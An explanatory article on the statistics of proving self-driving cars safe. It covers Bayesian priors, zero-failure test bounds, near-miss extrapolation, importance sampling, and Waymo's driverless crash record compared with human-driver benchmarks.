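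The reason is that a system exactly at the goal would have only a 37% chance of passing all 100,000 tests. With a prior confidence of 70%, the weight of that explanation is 0.7 × 0.37 ≈ 0.26. The most pessimistic alternative is a system that fails 10% of the time but whose tests all turn out like the first one. It would have a 90% chance of passing them all, so its weight is 0.0035 × 0.9 ≈ 0.003. That is about 1% of the first weight, which is roughly all the doubt that a 99% confidence claim allows. After 500,000 successes, the first weight has dropped to 0.005 and the second is unchanged, so the assessor's confidence is only about 60%.

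A bad system can keep passing tests for ordinary reasons. All the encounters may be easy, or the labels may omit the same pedestrians that the detector misses. More tests of the same kind cannot reveal either problem, so the assessor has to rule them out with other evidence.

### Can good data supply the prior?

Zhao and colleagues expect the prior confidence to come mainly from parts of the car that do not use machine learning. For example, engineers can verify a simple program that brings the car to a safe stop, then ask what fraction of similar programs, verified in the same way, turned out to have no dangerous faults.

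BMW's engineers design the car so that fewer test miles are needed to show it is safe. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for building a car first and then trying to prove its safety by driving alone. In their example, three sensors vote on whether to brake. Recording each sensor's result over 1,000 encounters gives the same estimate as about 100,000 successful stops by the whole car. This hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors failing independently.

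For a learned detector, the obvious source for θ is the evidence about its training data: the coverage tables, label audits and comparisons with the operating domain. To turn this evidence into a value, an assessor would need to know how often earlier detectors whose data passed the same checks failed in use. Suppose a company has built 20 such detectors and 18 met their goal. That suggests a θ of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%, and the detectors probably share data and staff, so they are not independent cases. No published record of this kind supports a value of θ for a new detector, let alone for a goal of one death in ten billion miles.

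A modest prior also does little to reduce testing. Suppose developers want to claim that a detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians, and their design goal is 0.1%. If they start with 70% confidence that the detector meets the goal, they need 232 encounters without a miss instead of 299. A crew that stages an encounter every five minutes could run the extra 67 in less than six hours, which is easier than justifying the 70%. If they start with 50% confidence, they need 326 encounters, more than without a prior.

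Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) reach a similar position in their templates for safety arguments. They attach the recorded doubts to a statistical claim and ask how much confidence remains, but say that calculating it is "very much a research topic". In many situations, they expect engineers to work on each doubt until it no longer matters in their judgment.

Evidence about data is better suited to supporting the test's assumptions. A separate team, independent drives and audited labels give reasons to believe that the good result did not come from an easy or mislabelled test set, though they do not show that the detector rarely fails. In Salako and Zhao's terms, this evidence lowers the probability that the tests are correlated. In their example that probability was 0.35%, and it had far more effect than the assessor would expect from so small a doubt.

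### Failure rates cell by cell

Testers can also weight results on a much finer scale than day and night. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight it by the cell's share of real use. There may be thousands of cells, defined by features such as distance and clothing, or by regions of an embedding. If a cell has few images, testers can slightly alter them, for instance in brightness, and count how often the network's answer becomes wrong. This assumes that the altered images resemble the variety in the cell, but brightening a picture of one coat doesn't test how the network handles a different coat.

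Dividing test data into cells adds no information by itself. A common estimate of the failure rate in a cell with k failures in n tests is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which assumes beforehand that all failure rates are equally likely. If 3,000 encounters in a single cell produce no misses, the estimate is 0.03%. Spreading the same encounters over 1,000 cells, with three in each, raises the estimate to 20% for every cell and therefore for the whole. A developer who reports a low figure from cells with few tests must have assumed something more, usually that neighbouring cells behave alike.

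In empty cells, the assumption decides everything. Suppose they make up 0.5% of use:

| Assumed failure rate in empty cells | Added to the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 100%, the worst case | 0.5 points |
| 50%, from the formula above | 0.25 points |
| 0.1%, copied from neighbouring cells | 0.0005 points |

If the detector must stay below 0.1%, it passes only under the last assumption. The calculation still helps developers decide what to record next, because it shows which cells contribute most to the uncertainty.

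A simpler bound covers tests whose mix of conditions differs from use. If no kind of situation is more than r times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate under test conditions. The zero-failure bound of 3/n then becomes 3r/n. For example, if a test of 3,000 encounters has only a tenth of the real share of night encounters, r is 10 and the limit is 1% rather than 0.1%. Calculating the bound requires only the largest ratio, not results for each category. But the ratio must hold for every feature that matters to the network, including those that nobody recorded, and r is infinite if the test leaves out a situation that occurs in use, such as encounters with wheelchair users.

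### Extrapolating from near misses

Accidents are rare, but every encounter has a margin that developers can measure. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often a quantity goes beyond anything yet observed, and engineers have long used it for floods. For driving, the analyst sets a threshold for a near miss and fits a curve to the margins beyond it. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that a margin exceeds a high threshold by more than y is approximately

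(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, this becomes e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ makes very extreme cases more likely, and a negative one puts a limit on how extreme they can be.

In this invented example, a car at 72 km/h approaches a pedestrian standing in its lane. The margin is the time the car would take to reach the pedestrian without braking, measured when it begins to brake. The car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, so it hits the pedestrian if the margin is below 1.25 seconds. In 10,000 encounters there are no collisions, but 100 have margins below 2.5 seconds, by an average of 0.15 seconds.

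| Shape ξ | Estimated collisions per encounter |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 in a million |
| 0 | 2.4 in a million |
| −0.1 | 7 in a billion |
| −0.2 | None, ever |

With only 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish neighbouring rows. Changing ξ by one standard error makes the estimate of 2.4 in a million about six times higher or more than 300 times lower. By the zero-failure bound, showing that rate directly would take more than a million encounters. The method appears to cut this testing by over 99%, but the saving depends on that uncertain estimate.

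The answer also depends on how the analyst measures the margin. They could instead describe the same encounters by the braking the car needs to stop, which is 10 divided by the time left. A collision then occurs above 8 metres per second squared and a near miss above 4, so the events are the same as before. The 100 near misses now exceed the threshold by 0.28 on average, and the curve with ξ = 0 gives 5 collisions in a billion encounters, almost 500 times fewer than the first estimate. Fitting ξ as well would narrow the gap, but 100 near misses are too few to estimate ξ well enough to close it.

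Extrapolating from near misses assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. Late braking fits this assumption, but a detector that never recognises someone wearing a particular coat does not, because the car drives on at full speed and no series of increasingly close near misses precedes the collision. If this failure happens once in 20,000 encounters, there is a 61% chance that 10,000 encounters contain no case of it. The fitted curve would then put the collision rate about 20 times too low.

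Some companies also count disengagements, when the car hands control to a safety driver or the driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues argue against using the falling rate as evidence of safety. Drivers intervene in some harmless situations and fail to notice some dangerous ones. As the car improves, they may trust it more and watch less closely, which lowers the count without making the road safer. Statistical models can forecast the number of disengagements well from Waymo's record over 51 months, but a downward trend does not show that the latest software update, which is the version on the road, was an improvement.

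### Testing dangerous situations more often

In importance sampling, testers draw situations from a distribution q in which dangerous ones are common, instead of from p, the distribution in real traffic. They then weight each failure by p/q for its situation, so that the average estimates the failure rate in real traffic.

Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked car, and a simulated car hits the pedestrian in 10% of these encounters and never has a collision in any other kind. The collision rate is then one in 100,000 encounters. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 collisions, or 10 million ordinary encounters. If the testers simulate only the dangerous kind and weight each collision by 1/10,000 to account for its rarity, they get the same precision from 900 runs, about 11,000 times fewer.

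Oversampling dangerous encounters can give a misleading collision rate if the car also fails where testers didn't expect it to. Suppose they run 900 dangerous encounters and 100 ordinary ones, and the car also hits someone in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, which doubles the true rate. With 99.9% probability, the 100 ordinary runs contain no collision, and the testers report half the true rate with a misleadingly small margin of error. Otherwise, a single collision, weighted by about 10 because ordinary encounters were undersampled, raises the estimate to about 1%, some 500 times the true rate. The estimate also inherits any error in the assumed frequency of dangerous encounters, one in 10,000, which has to come from traffic data.

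### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo has the largest published record of driverless driving. According to its safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The crash counts in the first three rows below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

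| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to estimate the reduction in crashes causing any injury. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the reduction is between 79% and 85% after allowing for chance. For serious injuries, the estimate is based on three crashes and the range is 85% to 99%, so the reduction is still large. Waymo marks a crash as unknown when it cannot obtain the police report in time, but even three additional serious-injury crashes would leave a reduction of about 90%.

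Mileage in a single city can be too low to show that the cars are safer. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over its 8.6 million miles there. A car no safer than they are would have had a 15% chance of causing none.

The headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the whole distance. The mileage does not yet establish a lower death rate at 95% confidence, because the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than the cars have driven, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. Inferring a lower death rate from the large fall in serious injuries is reasonable, but it assumes that driverless cars have about the same ratio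 of deaths to serious injuries as human drivers.

Minor crashes are hard to compare because Waymo and human drivers report them differently. Waymo has had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about 60% of crashes with only property damage unreported. Police also miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injuries. Without that correction, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction, so they probably favour human drivers slightly.

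The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, dealt with minor crashes differently. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them.

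IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes as 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The judgements were subjective, but the reviewers would have had to count about 200 crashes instead of 64 to make the rates equal. The federal reports for the period contained no fatal crash. A fleet with the national death rate would have had a 58% chance of the same result over 50 million miles, so the absence of fatal crashes provides almost no evidence about deaths.

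### Which human drivers?

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human benchmark, which varies more between cities than Waymo's rate does. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco has the largest reduction, 90%, because its benchmark is the highest.

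In the IIHS study, San Francisco has one of the smallest reductions, 35%. The two figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and they also use different human benchmarks. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. If robotaxis spend most of their time on crowded central streets, the wider comparison makes them look worse.

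Both studies left freeways out of the human figures, so the results apply to ordinary streets. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the restriction to urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Both benchmarks include drunk and tired drivers and old cars, which makes sense for estimating how many injuries the service prevents. A passenger who would otherwise drive carefully in a new car with automatic braking needs a stricter benchmark, which can't be calculated from these data.

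Crash counts also leave out hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Streetsblog lists blocking emergency vehicles, blocking bicycle lanes and illegally passing school buses. Waymo's school bus recalls show that a fleet with a good crash record can still have a defect.

### Old miles and new software

Several versions of Waymo's system drove the 271 million miles, so the crash rates are averages over all of them. Waymo describes replacing many specialised programs with fewer, larger networks.

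A total like this changes slowly when recent performance changes. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the cars drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. If their injury crash rate had been twice as high in those months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%, so recent miles have to be examined separately.

At about 17 million miles a month, a new version as safe as the old one would have around 11 injury crashes in its first month, so a doubling to 23 would probably be noticed. The expected number of serious injuries is only 0.2, and a version ten times worse would still have a 15% chance of having none that month.

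Zhao and colleagues extended their theorem to cover how much an old version's mileage counts towards a new version. The assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to claim the human fatality rate given 90% prior confidence. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further miles. If it is 99%, it needs 19 million without a death, and if it is 80%, it needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million needed for a system assessed from scratch because the new version has no 90% prior confidence of its own, only the weaker claim that it is probably as good as its predecessor. A retrained network therefore needs evidence for φ, such as results for both versions on the same test encounters. The same method applies to a move to a new city, where φ is the probability that the new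 streets are no more dangerous for the system than the old ones.
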